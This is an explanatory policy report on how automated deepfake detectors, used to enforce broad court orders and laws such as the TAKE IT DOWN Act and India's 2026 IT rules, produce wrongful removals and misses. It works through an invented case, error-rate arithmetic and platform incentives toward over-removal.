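# Error costs when automated detectors enforce broad orders against synthetic media

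## Broad orders, automated detectors and the two kinds of error

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that AI has made or materially altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they never did or said. Courts and legislatures increasingly give online platforms broad orders, which describe the deepfakes to remove instead of listing each one. The description often covers items that nobody has posted yet. People cannot check every upload to a large platform against a description, so platforms use detectors, which are classifiers that score how likely an item is to be synthetic.

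Detectors make two kinds of error, flagging genuine recordings and missing fakes. Some synthetic media is lawful, so under a broad order even a detector that is never wrong about an item's origin can lead a platform to delete lawful speech.

### From the order to the appeal

In an invented case, a finance minister named Joan Pike sues over fake videos of her that have been circulating for weeks. A court orders the large platforms to remove all present and future deepfakes of her within 24 hours of their appearing. The order exempts parody and news reporting, which the country's law protects. Real orders come close to this. According to The Pioneer's *Bombay HC Orders Takedown of AI Deepfakes Targeting Gadkari* (2026), an Indian judge ruled that a minister could report future deepfakes directly to the platforms, and asked whether the platforms had any way to find such posts themselves.

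Four videos of Pike then appear on one platform. The first is an advertisement in which an AI-made Pike urges pensioners to invest their savings in a nonexistent scheme. The second is a comedian's sketch, captioned as AI parody, in which an AI-made Pike sings the budget as an opera. The third is a real recording. Someone used a phone to film Pike in a corridor calling her own tax plan a con, and the clip has since been cropped and sent through two messaging apps. The fourth is a television news report about the fraud, which plays twelve seconds of the fake advertisement so that viewers will recognise it.

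Software cannot execute a court order as written, so an engineer has to turn it into an instruction, such as "find every video that contains Pike's face, run the detector on it, and remove whatever scores above 0.90." The software finds the face by comparing each video with a stored reference. The detector has no reference, so it has to predict which category the video belongs to. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach distinguish these two tasks, matching and prediction, in *Algorithmic content moderation* (2020). The instruction omits the order's exception for parody and news because neither task can apply it.

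The detector looks for traces of synthesis in the file. A 2024 overview by NIST, the US standards institute, lists many such traces, including shadows that do not fit the lighting, sound out of step with movement, an odd distribution of spatial frequencies, and the noise pattern left by a camera sensor or a generative model. The output is often a single score that represents the probability that the item is synthetic. Suppose the advertisement gets 0.97, the sketch 0.99, the news report 0.94 and the corridor recording 0.92. The high score for a real recording is unsurprising, because the file was cropped and sent through messaging apps. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a detector may learn how files were handled instead of how AI synthesises an image.

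A score has no effect until somebody sets a threshold above which the platform flags or removes an item. Platforms often set more than one. Meta explained in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that it kept a high threshold for automatic removal of hate speech, and that doubtful posts might lose distribution or go to a reviewer. Gorwa and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for Facebook's terrorism classifier, where the score set a post's place in the reviewers' queue and only very high scores led to removal without human review. Pike's platform also has a review queue, for scores between 0.60 and 0.90. But all four videos score above that band, and with a 24-hour deadline the platform removes them before anybody has watched them.

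Each uploader gets a notice that the platform has removed a video under a court order about synthetic media, with a link to an appeal form. The swindler ignores the notice and opens another account. The comedian appeals, and a reviewer who sees the caption may well restore the sketch, though perhaps a week after the budget. Whoever filmed the corridor has to persuade a stranger that the recording is real, which is harder. NIST notes that many platforms strip at least some metadata from uploads, so any record of origin that the phone attached may be gone. Appeals can also be slow even when the law is on the uploader's side. Gorwa and colleagues cite research on YouTube's copyright system, where winning a clear case of fair use (the American exception for purposes such as parody and teaching) could take months and require legal help.

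### Two questions and one score

Only the removal of the advertisement was right. The corridor recording is authentic, and the sketch and the news report are lawful. The platform got all three wrong because its instruction did not distinguish whether an item is synthetic from whether the order or the law forbids it. A detector assesses only whether an item is synthetic.

Jia and colleagues set out the steps that such an instruction runs together. They write verification as a chain,

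x → S(x, σ) → E(q | x, σ) → a

in which x is the item, S the signals that a verifier can observe under conditions σ, E the verifier's assessment of one limited claim q, and a the action that follows. None of the arrows is automatic, and the action should depend on the cost of being wrong as well as on the assessment. A score that is good enough to move an item up a review queue may be far too weak to support a public accusation. In Pike's case the detector assessed the claim "AI made or altered this video". The court cared about another claim, "this video breaches the order", and the platform went from the assessment of the one to an action that only the other could justify.

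The news report shows that even the question of origin may have no clear answer. An item may be only partly synthetic, and NIST observes that judging whether the manipulated part is substantial can be subjective. Jia and colleagues propose calling an item synthetic only when a generative step has materially changed the property in question. By that test, the broadcaster's twelve seconds are synthetic as a record of Pike but genuine as a record of the fraud. A detector that returns one score for the whole video cannot capture this distinction. The counts below include the news report among the lawful synthetic items, meaning those that the law protects or the order does not cover.

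Decisions about AI videos often depend on a legal or policy question once everyone agrees on the video's origin. The Oversight Board (2026), a panel whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, considered an AI-generated war video that risked misleading the public at a critical time. It wanted a "High Risk AI" label on the video, but found that the post did not meet Meta's threshold for removal, a risk of imminent physical harm or violence. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* records the company's decision to leave up a clip of Péter Magyar, then Hungary's main opposition leader, because it did not break the misinformation policy. Meta also decided against an AI label, noting that the clip seemed intended as comedy and so was unlikely to carry a particularly high risk of deceiving the public. According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician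 Posted Before Hungarian Election*, the Board took up the case but lost it when the user deleted the post. The European fact-checkers' network EFCSN considered the clip borderline, with realistic but exaggerated imagery and mismatched sound. It thought a fact-checker would probably have had to look at how users reacted, information no detector has when a file arrives, before deciding whether to debunk it.

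Some software does attempt the legal or policy question. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) concerns image filters that follow a written policy, and one of its sample policies forbids making and sharing deepfakes "with malicious intent". A caption or an account's history may be a fair hint of intent, so a filter that uses those should do better on the comedian's sketch than a detector that analyses only pixels. Its result would still be a guess about intent, which platforms do not leave to their ordinary human reviewers. For example, a deepfake of the retired footballer Ronaldo Nazário advertised an online game. Meta's rule against fake endorsements applied, but according to the Oversight Board's *New Case on Scams Features AI Video of Brazilian Soccer Legend Ronaldo*, only the company's specialised "escalation" teams could enforce it, because enforcement needs additional context.

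### Counting the errors

Suppose that over the following month the platform finds 10,000 videos of Pike, runs the detector on all of them and removes everything above the threshold. The numbers are invented.

| Videos showing Pike | Flagged and removed | Left up | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Authentic | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |
| Synthetic and lawful | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Synthetic and in breach of the order | 630 | 70 | 700 |
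| All | 990 | 9,010 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of checked items that are synthetic, here 1,000 of 10,000 videos, or 10%. A false positive is an authentic item that the detector flags. The detector flags 90 of the 9,000 authentic videos, so the false-positive rate is 1%. Recall is the share of synthetic items that the detector flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The 100 synthetic videos it does not flag are misses.

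Precision is the share of flagged items that the detector or the platform was right to flag, so it depends on what counts as right. For the same detector in the same month, precision is 900 out of 990, or about 91%, if the item only has to be synthetic, and 630 out of 990, or about 64%, if it has to breach the order. Both figures also depend on prevalence. If 1% of items were synthetic instead of 10%, the same recall and false-positive rate would leave only about 48% of flagged items synthetic, by Jia and colleagues' calculation.

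A wrongful removal is the removal of an authentic item or a lawful synthetic one. The table has 360 wrongful removals, and in 270 of them the detector was correct that the item was synthetic. A detector with no false positives and no misses would remove all 1,000 synthetic videos, including 300 lawful ones, so wrongful removals would fall only from 360 to 300. It would help Pike much more, because it would remove the 70 breaching videos that stayed up. But it would also remove the 30 lawful synthetic videos that stayed up only because the detector missed them.

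Raising a detector's threshold spares more authentic recordings but lets more fraud through. Human enforcement involves the same tradeoff. In its June 2025 ruling on the Ronaldo advertisement, the Oversight Board concluded from public reporting that Meta was probably allowing significant amounts of scam content to avoid removing a small number of genuine celebrity endorsements.

Companies and engineers use the same terms for different things. In Meta's *False Positive Volume*, a false positive is an incorrect enforcement action against a person or creator. The engineers who built the detector would count the comedian's sketch as a correct detection, but Meta would count it as a false positive if its policies allowed the sketch. Meta's precision figures likewise measure whether removed content broke its policies. According to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, more than 90% of removals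 on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so about one in ten was a mistake. Meta bases these figures on samples labelled by people, and concedes that the labellers sometimes err; it may have two people review an item and a third settle disagreements. The figures also pool every policy Meta enforces, so they do not show how often it wrongly removes a video as a deepfake, a rate that could be much higher or lower than one in ten.

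### Who bears each error

Wrongful removals harm both speakers and their audiences. The comedian's joke is unavailable during the week when it would have been funny. When the corridor recording is removed, the larger loss probably falls on voters, who do not hear what their finance minister thinks of her own tax plan, while the person who obtained the order gains. Gorwa and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which automated systems built to catch terrorist material removed thousands of YouTube videos that activists and civil society groups had uploaded to document atrocities in the Syrian civil war.

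Misses harm the people whom deepfakes depict and the viewers whom they deceive. The Ronaldo advertisement stayed up after more than 50 reports that it was a scam, and had more than 600,000 views, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta isn't doing enough*. For the person depicted, a miss can also mean a long appeal. *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Facebook video, posted in November 2025, that showed a Labour councillor in Scotland making inflammatory comments about refugees that she had never made. She and another person reported it, but Meta's systems did not send it to a human reviewer, and both appeals failed. The Board ordered its removal in September 2026.

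Wrongful removals harm speech, and misses can harm both speech and reputations. In a ruling quoted in Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more*, the Board found that sexualised deepfake videos disproportionately affect women and girls and deter people from taking part in public life. Both kinds of error can also damage evidence. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) lists "evidentiary risk" among the harms of deepfakes, alongside risks to information, to identity and to the person harassed, but a platform also damages evidence when it deletes the corridor recording.

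### Why the evidence comes partly from elsewhere

There is very little direct measurement of either error under broad orders against deepfakes, because the orders are new, outsiders cannot inspect what a platform has removed, and platforms pool their own figures. Copyright enforcement and site blocking have longer records. YouTube began experimenting with automated copyright monitoring in 2006, and its software likewise merges two questions, whether a video contains a protected work and whether the law permits the use. Gorwa and colleagues cite several empirical studies that found substantial overblocking, the blocking of lawful material along with the target. Site blocking offers the closest legal parallel to Pike's order, the dynamic injunction, which a claimant can extend to new addresses without a new ruling on each. Researchers can also check site blocking from outside by trying to reach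 the site. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues, 2025) treats overblocking there as false positives and underblocking, the failure to cover every intended target, as false negatives. The error rates from these fields do not transfer to deepfake detection, because a copyright filter has the original work to compare with and a blocking list has an address, while the detector that judged Pike's corridor recording had only the file.

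## What the orders and laws demand of platforms

The order in Joan Pike's case required the platforms themselves to look for the deepfakes. Many real orders and laws require less. How much they require determines what software a platform needs and what causes its mistakes.

### Named items, identical copies and described kinds

The narrowest duty is to remove specific items that someone outside the platform has identified by link. A broader duty adds identical copies of those items, so the platform has to search, but it only needs to compare files. The broadest duty covers anything that fits a description, such as "deepfakes of the finance minister". A platform can comply with that only by judging videos that nobody has reported.

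Under a duty limited to named items, the platform would have removed the fraudulent advertisement once Pike reported it. If the duty also covered identical copies, the platform would have caught the same file when the swindler reposted it from his new account. Neither duty would have led the platform to the corridor recording unless somebody reported it, though Pike's staff might well have reported it as fake. Narrow duties can cause wrongful removals too, but these start with a mistaken or dishonest complaint rather than a detector's score.

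### The Take It Down Act

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish intimate images without the consent of the person shown and, since 19 May 2026, has required platforms to run a removal process. The person in the image, or someone authorised to act for them, sends a signed request that identifies the image, gives contact details and states a good-faith belief that there was no consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and to "make reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". This duty covers only the reported image and those copies, so if a harasser makes a new fake from the same photograph, the victim has to send a new request.

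The removal part of the Act treats real and synthetic images alike, so a platform never has to work out whether an image is synthetic, even though the Act's full title mentions deepfakes. Whoever handles a request has to decide whether the image is intimate, whether it shows the person in question and whether that person consented. A synthetic-media detector cannot help with any of these decisions. The criminal part does have a separate offence for "digital forgeries", which are intimate images that AI or other software has produced or altered and that a reasonable person could not distinguish from real ones.

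Finding copies is a matching task. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the statute's removal requirements, has advised platforms to consider hashing, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Hashing reduces a file to a short code that software can use to recognise the file if it is uploaded again. The advice seems to go further than the statute, whose phrase "known identical copies" does not obviously include copies uploaded later.

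Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a platform risks more by removing too little than by removing too much. A platform that does not reasonably comply breaks an FTC rule, and *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live*, a guide for companies by the law firm WilmerHale, puts the possible penalty at $53,088 per violation. The Act protects platforms that remove an image in good faith when the facts make unlawful publication apparent, even if the image turns out to be lawful. WilmerHale advises companies to consider this protection when they write their rules for close cases. A platform that removed everything on request without reviewing it might not meet the conditions for protection, but the Act's removal provisions set no penalty for wrongful removal or for sending a false request.

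The Act does not require platforms to notify uploaders or offer them an appeal, though a platform may offer one voluntarily. It also does not provide for a counter-notice, the formal reply with which an uploader can contest a takedown under American copyright law. By contrast, the FTC's guidance recommends that platforms give requesters a tracking number and tell them whether the image was removed and, if not, why.

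The Take It Down Act's criminal offence excludes images that depict a matter of public concern and good-faith disclosures for purposes such as medical education or legal proceedings, but its removal provisions do not repeat these exceptions. A politician could therefore request the removal of a newsworthy intimate photograph of themselves that a journalist had posted without committing a crime. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that intimate images published without consent do serious and gendered harm, but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". Whether that description is fair depends largely on how many removal requests are false.

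An official compilation of the TAKE IT DOWN Act listed no amendments in January 2026. The two legal guides, both written after the platform duties began, describe the same 48-hour rule.

### India's rules of February 2026

India's rules contain duties of all three breadths. The amendments published in the Gazette of India (2026) on 10 February took effect ten days later. They bind "intermediaries", a legal term that includes social media platforms.

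For named items, the main change is a shorter deadline. A platform now has three hours, instead of 36, to act on a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official. The deadline applies to unlawful material of any origin, and SCC Online's *IT Rules 2026 AI and Intermediary Compliance* (2026) lists defamation and contempt of court among the grounds. Platforms also have less time to handle complaints people make to them directly. Chambers and Partners' *Government Notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) gives the new limits as two hours, down from 24, for complaints about nudity, sexual acts, impersonation or morphed images; 36 hours, down from 72, for complaints about a range of other unlawful or misleading content; and seven days, down from 15, for other grievances.

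Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) describes a government portal called Sahyog, through which a number of agencies and state governments can send takedown notices "with little transparency and even fewer safeguards". With a court order, a judge has at least considered the law before the three hours begin, but the platform may be the only outside check on an official's notice.

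Platforms with more than 5 million registered users in India have further duties, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026). They must use automated tools to find depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, as well as content identical to what they have already removed on official direction. Before February they only had to "endeavour to deploy" such tools.

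Under the broadest duties, which are new, any intermediary whose service may enable people to make or share synthetic media must deploy "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to stop synthetic media that violates any law. The rules single out sexual material, invasions of privacy, false documents, material about obtaining weapons or explosives, and false depictions of people or events that are likely to deceive. Other synthetic media must carry a label and, where feasible, permanent metadata. Before publishing anything, the largest platforms must also ask the uploader whether it is synthetic and check the answer with "automated tools or other suitable mechanisms".

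The definition of synthetic media excludes routine editing and compression that do not materially change the meaning. Pike's corridor recording would therefore not count as synthetic, but the platform's software would have to recognise that. The comedian's sketch is a harder case because the rules have no exception for parody. However, they forbid false depictions of people only where these are likely to deceive, so a clear caption might make the sketch permissible, and the platform could leave it up with a label. A wrong label is usually a milder error than a removal, but it would still do damage on the corridor recording because voters would mistake a real admission for a fake.

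The government added the exclusions for ordinary editing after publishing a draft in October 2025. According to JSA's *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026), another law firm's guide, the draft mainly covered labelling and disclosure. It did not include the express duty to block unlawful synthetic media or the shorter deadlines.

In India, as in the United States, removing an item is the safer choice for the platform. Indian law normally gives platforms "safe harbour" from liability for what users post, as long as they meet certain conditions. A large platform that knowingly permits, promotes or fails to act on synthetic media that breaks the rules has failed in its due diligence and may lose that protection. But under Rule 2(1B), a platform does not breach the safe-harbour conditions by removing material in compliance with the rules, including when automated tools alerted it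 to the violation.

Rule 2(1B) is narrower than the American immunity. It preserves safe harbour but does not expressly bar uploaders from bringing claims over wrongful removals. In practice the difference may be small, since the amendments set no penalty for wrongful removal and give uploaders no new right to notice or appeal. An uploader can presumably use the general grievance channel, with its seven-day limit.

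The *Corrigenda* (2026) that India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published on 26 February corrected the names of criminal statutes but changed no deadlines. By April, the government had proposed further amendments, which Human Rights Watch opposed.

### The Sadhguru injunction

Sadhguru Jagadish Vasudev is an Indian spiritual leader with millions of followers. In 2025 he and his foundation sued over AI-made videos and images that used his face and voice to promote investments and hair products, and over YouTube channels that presented AI-generated talks as his teaching. On 30 May, a Delhi High Court judge granted a "dynamic+" injunction in *Sadhguru Jagadish Vasudev & Anr. versus Igor Isakov & Ors* (2025). Indian courts had already used this type of order against film and television piracy. The order is interim, and the judge made it without hearing the people behind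 the videos.

The order starts with a list of accounts and web addresses. Platforms must also disable any further accounts that the plaintiffs later identify in an affidavit (a sworn statement). If a new deepfake appears on YouTube, the plaintiffs can ask Google, which owns the site, to remove it within 36 hours. If Google doubts a request, the plaintiffs may go back to court. The order covers any future deepfake that fits its description, but the plaintiffs must find and name each one. No judge reviews a later item unless Google objects, and the order gives the uploader no role in the process. It does not expressly exempt parody or news.

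Other Indian orders, including the Bombay ruling for the minister Nitin Gadkari, follow the same design. The Pioneer's *Take down YouTube channels hosting deepfake videos of Rajat Sharma* describes an order for a television journalist that gave Google 48 hours to remove any fakes he reported later.

In October 2025, the Sadhguru case moved towards automated removal. His lawyer argued that Sadhguru should not have to keep reporting the same content, and cited the Indian rule on identical copies. Google offered to continue removing any links he reported. The Delhi High Court told the two sides to meet so that the plaintiffs could identify content that broke Google's advertising policy. Google then had to "make an endeavor" to remove "identical or similar content" through its technology, or file an affidavit explaining any technological limitations or reservations. Matching can find a re-encoded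 copy of an advertisement, but Google would need a detector or some other classifier to find a new fake with a different script. The order does not specify whether "similar" content includes such fakes.

The same hearing also dealt with a named post that may have been wrongly removed. X had taken down the post, which used an animated, AI-generated Sadhguru to promote a digital collectible. X's lawyer called it satire, but only to argue that the company should not have to identify the user. Sadhguru's lawyer answered that the user was selling something, and dropped the demand for the user's details. The court recorded that X had complied and did not decide whether the post was satire.

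| | Take It Down Act | India: official directions and complaints | India: duties on synthetic media | Sadhguru injunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Intimate images without consent, real or synthetic | Unlawful material of any origin | Unlawful synthetic media; labels for the rest | Unauthorised use of Sadhguru's face, voice and name |
| Breadth | Named items and identical copies | Named items; identical copies for the largest platforms | Described kinds | Named items, to which the plaintiffs can add; "identical or similar" content since October 2025 |
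| Future items | Not expressly; the FTC advises blocking re-uploads | Identical copies only | Yes | Yes |
| Who decides | The platform, at the request of the person shown | A court or official; the platform for complaints | The platform | The plaintiffs, then the court if Google objects |
| Deadline | 48 hours | 3 hours for directions; 2 hours, 36 hours or 7 days for complaints | Before publication | 36 hours for new deepfakes on YouTube |
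| Penalty for leaving an item up | Up to $53,088 per violation | Possible loss of safe harbour | Possible loss of safe harbour | Contempt of court |
| Penalty for wrongful removal | None; immunity if in good faith | None in the amendments | None in the amendments | None in the order |
| Uploader's remedy | None in the Act | General grievance channel | General grievance channel | Listed defendants can reply in court; no procedure for later uploaders |
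| Is a detector needed? | No | No | In practice, to check declarations; likely for blocking | Not at first; likely if "similar" includes new fakes |

### Where a detector becomes necessary

Only the Indian rules come close to requiring a detector, though the word does not appear in them. A platform that has to check an uploader's claim that a video is real can look for a watermark or metadata. If the uploader has removed these, only the picture and sound remain, and nobody can examine those by hand for every upload. Hogan Lovells reads the rules the same way and tells platforms they must implement detection tools.

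The duty to block unlawful synthetic media doesn't strictly require platforms to use a detector, but it makes them likely to. Sexual abuse material is illegal whether or not AI made it, so a filter only needs to detect the abuse. But if a video shows a minister calling her own tax plan a con, whether the platform must block it depends on whether she actually said it.

The Take It Down Act, India's official directions and the original Sadhguru order do not require platforms to use a detector, because someone else identifies the item. A platform may still choose to use one. For example, an employee with two hours to answer a complaint about a "morphed" video could run it through a detector and rely on the score instead of investigating.

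### Speed and unreliable detection

The Indian government argues for speed because deepfakes do damage that a later removal cannot repair. Sourav (2026), in *India Notifies 2026 IT Rules to Regulate AI and Deepfakes*, lists the dangers as irreversible harm to reputations, interference in elections and public disorder, and describes the new deadlines as the end of an "era of leisurely compliance". The judge in the Sadhguru case reasoned similarly. He feared that false messages would spread rapidly, and thought it implausible to expect the plaintiffs to chase every unknown operator when blocked sites reappear under slightly altered addresses. This reasoning is persuasive for intimate images and for fraud, since a pensioner could lose their savings to Pike's fake advertisement in an afternoon.

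WITNESS (2025), an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, asked the government to withdraw platforms' duty to verify uploaders' declarations automatically, because "AI detection is not an exact science". The government kept the duty. WITNESS's *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) welcomes the narrower definition of synthetic media and accepts short deadlines for child abuse material and intimate images. It mainly objects that detectors give inconsistent results across file types and contexts, so platforms could flag authentic footage of abuses while missing sophisticated fakes. It adds that the rules have no procedure for correcting such mistakes. Tech Policy Press' *India Bets on AI Detection* describes how detection results helped to discredit a photograph of a real protest in Tehran after somebody had altered it with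 an editing tool.

WITNESS bases its claim about detectors on its own benchmark and its experience checking suspected deepfakes. Its statement on the rules gives no error rates, so it does not show how often an Indian platform would be wrong. Unreliable detection matters most for the duties to verify and block, which have no deadline in hours. The three-hour limit applies to items that a court or official has already identified, and the danger there is that nobody has time to question a bad direction. WITNESS also makes this criticism, noting that the same three hours apply to child exploitation and to defamation, and that platforms therefore have reason to remove first and review later. The Week's *From draft to notification* (2026) likewise argues that the rules keep the form of a notice system but the short deadlines change how it works in practice.

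For material other than child abuse and intimate images, WITNESS wanted platforms to notify users before a removal, give them time to contest it, and publish the number of removals and the error rates. The government adopted none of this. Neither the Take It Down Act nor the Sadhguru order requires platforms to publish how often they remove material by mistake.

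## The arithmetic and incentives of error costs

Without published error rates, outsiders can only estimate how many removals are wrong. A first estimate requires the prevalence of synthetic media, the detector's recall and its false-positive rate. Explaining why a platform might knowingly accept a high error rate also requires comparing what a wrongful removal costs the platform with what a miss costs it.

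### How rare fakes produce false alarms

Suppose a platform checks N items. Let π be the prevalence of synthetic media among them, r the detector's recall and f its false-positive rate. There are πN synthetic items, and the detector flags rπN of them. There are (1 − π)N authentic items, and it flags f(1 − π)N of those. The share of flagged items that are synthetic is therefore

precision = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

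When synthetic media is rare, most of a detector's flags can be wrong even if it catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags only 1% of authentic items. Suppose it checks 10 million uploads, of which 1% are synthetic. It flags 90,000 of the 100,000 synthetic uploads and 99,000 of the 9.9 million authentic ones, so more than half its flags are wrong.

A flag multiplies the odds that an item is synthetic by r/f, which is 90 for this detector. The odds start at 1 to 99, so a flag raises them to 90 to 99, slightly worse than even.

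The rarer the target, the lower a detector's false-positive rate must be to keep the same precision. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) applies the same detection and false-positive rates to a hypothetical system that interrupts fraudulent calls and messages. If one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, precision falls to 8.3%, or about eleven false alarms for every attack stopped. At one in 10,000, it falls to 0.9%. To get back to about 47% at one in 1,000, the system would have to cut its false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1%. A real detector's rates also vary with the AI model that made an item and with later changes to the file.

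So far "right" has meant only that the item is synthetic. Suppose the platform has a broad duty like India's, and 5% of synthetic items breach it. If the detector catches lawful and unlawful fakes at the same rate, it flags 4,500 of the 5,000 items in breach. A platform that removes everything flagged makes 189,000 removals, of which 4,500, or 2.4%, are of items that breach the duty.

### Searching for one person

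If an order protects only Joan Pike, the invented finance minister, the platform can look for her face first and run the detector only on the videos that match. Suppose it is budget week and comedians have been making many videos of her. The face match leaves 10,000 videos, of which 30% are synthetic, but only one in ten of the synthetic videos breaches the order. The table is based on a face match that makes no mistakes.

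| | All uploads | Removed | Videos matching Pike's face | Removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Authentic | 9,900,000 | 99,000 | 7,000 | 70 |
| Synthetic and lawful | 95,000 | 85,500 | 2,700 | 2,430 |
| Synthetic and in breach | 5,000 | 4,500 | 300 | 270 |
| All | 10,000,000 | 189,000 | 10,000 | 2,770 |
| Share of removals that are synthetic | | 47.6% | | 97.5% |
| Share of removals in breach | | 2.4% | | 9.7% |

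The detector is the same in both cases, but after the face match 97.5% of its flags are correct about origin, because there are now three synthetic videos for every seven authentic ones. The platform removes only 70 authentic videos, but it also removes 2,430 lawful synthetic ones, nine for every video it was right to remove. Narrowing the search therefore prevents most of the detector's mistakes about origin, but not the removal of synthetic videos that the order doesn't forbid.

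Here too a better detector would hardly help, since even a perfect one would raise the share of correct removals only from 9.7% to 10%. If a detector catches lawful and unlawful fakes equally well, the share of removed items that breach the order cannot exceed the share of all synthetic items that do. That share probably varies widely. It may be low for a much-mocked politician and close to 100% for sexual deepfakes of a private person. A court could raise it to 100% by dropping the exception for parody and news, but that would not help the comedian whose parody is removed.

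### The cost-minimising threshold

Whether nine wrongful removals are too many for one right one depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that an item breaches the order, W the cost of a wrongful removal and M the cost of a miss. Removing the item has an expected cost of (1 − p)W, and leaving it up has an expected cost of pM. Removal is the cheaper choice when (1 − p)W < pM, which rearranges to

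p > W / (W + M)

If society considers a miss nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, so it would want the platform to remove anything with more than a 10% chance of being in breach. Suppose the platform itself loses $50,000 for a miss, which is close to the maximum penalty per violation under the Take It Down Act, and $5 for a wrongful removal, in lost advertising and the occasional complaint. Its threshold is then 5/50,005, or about 0.0001, so it would delete up to about 10,000 lawful videos to avoid leaving up one unlawful one.

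In the example with 10 million uploads, a flagged item has a 2.4% chance of being in breach, which is above the platform's threshold for removal but below society's. Removing all flagged items costs the platform about $26 million, nearly all of it for the 500 unlawful items the detector missed, while leaving everything up would cost it $250 million. If each wrongful removal counts as one unit of harm to society and each miss as nine, removing the flagged items causes 189,000 units of harm, about four times the 45,000 caused by leaving everything up.

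After the face match, the two choices are almost equally bad for society, at 2,770 units for removal and 2,700 for leaving everything up. A perfect detector would reduce the removal figure to exactly 2,700, but the two figures would match only by coincidence, because the example uses round numbers.

Human reviewers could distinguish the parody from the fraud, but this platform has little reason to pay them. Restoring all 2,500 lawful videos would save it $5 each, or $12,500, so it would pay at most about $4.50 to review each of the 2,770 flagged videos. If the reviewers wrongly cleared just one unlawful video in a thousand, the expected penalty on the 270 flagged unlawful videos would be $13,500, which exceeds the savings even before the reviewers are paid.

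The threshold rule treats W as constant, which cannot hold at large scale. A platform that removed most of its uploads would lose its users, and each further removal would cost it far more than $5. W also depends on how the platform treats an item. A label usually harms a speaker less than a deletion, so it requires less certainty. Jia and colleagues likewise want better calibration and review before a platform limits an item's reach or earnings than before it starts an inspection.

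The rule also needs a real probability, and a detector's score may not be one. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system the team had built and deployed, which combined five scores from three detectors of AI-made images. When four of the scores were missing and the fifth indicated a real image, the system returned a 0.9985 probability that AI had made it. The combining model's training data had included no missing scores. An early version erred in the other direction, recording a zero, which meant "confidently real", whenever a detector failed to open a file. A platform with a removal threshold of 0.90 would have deleted the image in the first case and left up the one in the second, though one system is not enough to establish how common such faults are.

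The platform has to multiply even a well-calibrated score by the share of similar synthetic items that breach the order to get the probability of a breach. In budget week, when one in ten such items breaches the order, a video of Pike that scores 0.99 has a 0.099 probability of being in breach, just under society's threshold of 0.1.

Choosing legal rules by the combined cost of both errors is a familiar method in American antitrust law. Frank Easterbrook set it out in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), where he argued that courts should worry more about condemning a useful business practice than about tolerating a harmful one. His reason was that competitors tend to erode a monopoly that a court has wrongly spared, while a mistaken precedent can suppress a useful practice everywhere. With synthetic media, neither error reliably corrects itself. Pike can report a fake that the platform missed,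 but the pensioner's savings may be gone by then. The comedian can appeal, but other comedians may stop using Pike's face.

### Why a platform removes more than a speaker would withhold

One result of the gap between the two thresholds is what legal scholars call collateral censorship, in which an intermediary suppresses another person's lawful speech because it fears liability for it. Michael Meyerson coined the term in 1995. Balkin (2018), in *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, describes the state targeting one party to control another's speech. The law can rest on the assumption that a newspaper will defend what its reporter wrote, but a platform has no such attachment to the millions of strangers who post on it.

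A platform has little stake in any one item. Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, lists what people get from speaking besides money: a reputation, revenge, the sense of having repaid a community, or the satisfaction of expressing themselves. The platform gets none of these benefits. It earns advertising revenue from users' posts in general, but that revenue hardly changes when one post disappears. In a passage Wu quotes, Meyerson reasons that if fear of liability makes speakers keep well clear of what is unlawful, distributors will "steer far wider still".

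Platforms are liable mostly for failing to remove material, and neither the Take It Down Act nor India's amendments penalise a wrongful removal. Even without a fine, defending a speaker costs money. In *Censorship by Proxy*, Kreimer (2006) observes that dropping a marginal website is almost always cheaper than hiring a lawyer. People who want to silence a critic can exploit this. Kreimer quotes a business magazine that advised companies to threaten the firm hosting a hostile blog, since it might cut the blogger off to avoid the trouble.

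The platform also knows less than the speaker. Whoever filmed Pike in the corridor knows that the recording is real and may have witnesses, while the platform has only a file, a detector score and a deadline. Wu adds that the most valuable speech can be the riskiest to carry, such as a whistleblower's true allegation. The corridor recording fits this description because voters badly need it if it is real, but it is what the court meant to stop if it is fake.

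Kreimer doubts that speakers who value an item enough would pay the platform to take the risk of carrying it, though in theory they could. Doug Lichtman and Eric Posner, by contrast, expected internet providers to charge risky users more instead of cutting them off. Kreimer points out that many intermediaries earn their money from advertising and have no way to collect such a payment. Those that could charge more would have to set prices by type of customer, so a careful satirist would pay for the average satirist's risk. And people who are willing to speak out because of their convictions, or because they have nothing to lose, may still lack the money to pay.

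Finally, outsiders seldom correct the result, because users may not know that the platform has removed something and the platform has little reason to defend it in court. Kreimer recounts that Pennsylvania made about 400 demands for internet providers to block sites that allegedly held child abuse images. In all but one case, the providers complied without waiting for a court order. When one provider insisted on an order, the state's attorney general issued a press release that in effect accused it of helping paedophiles.

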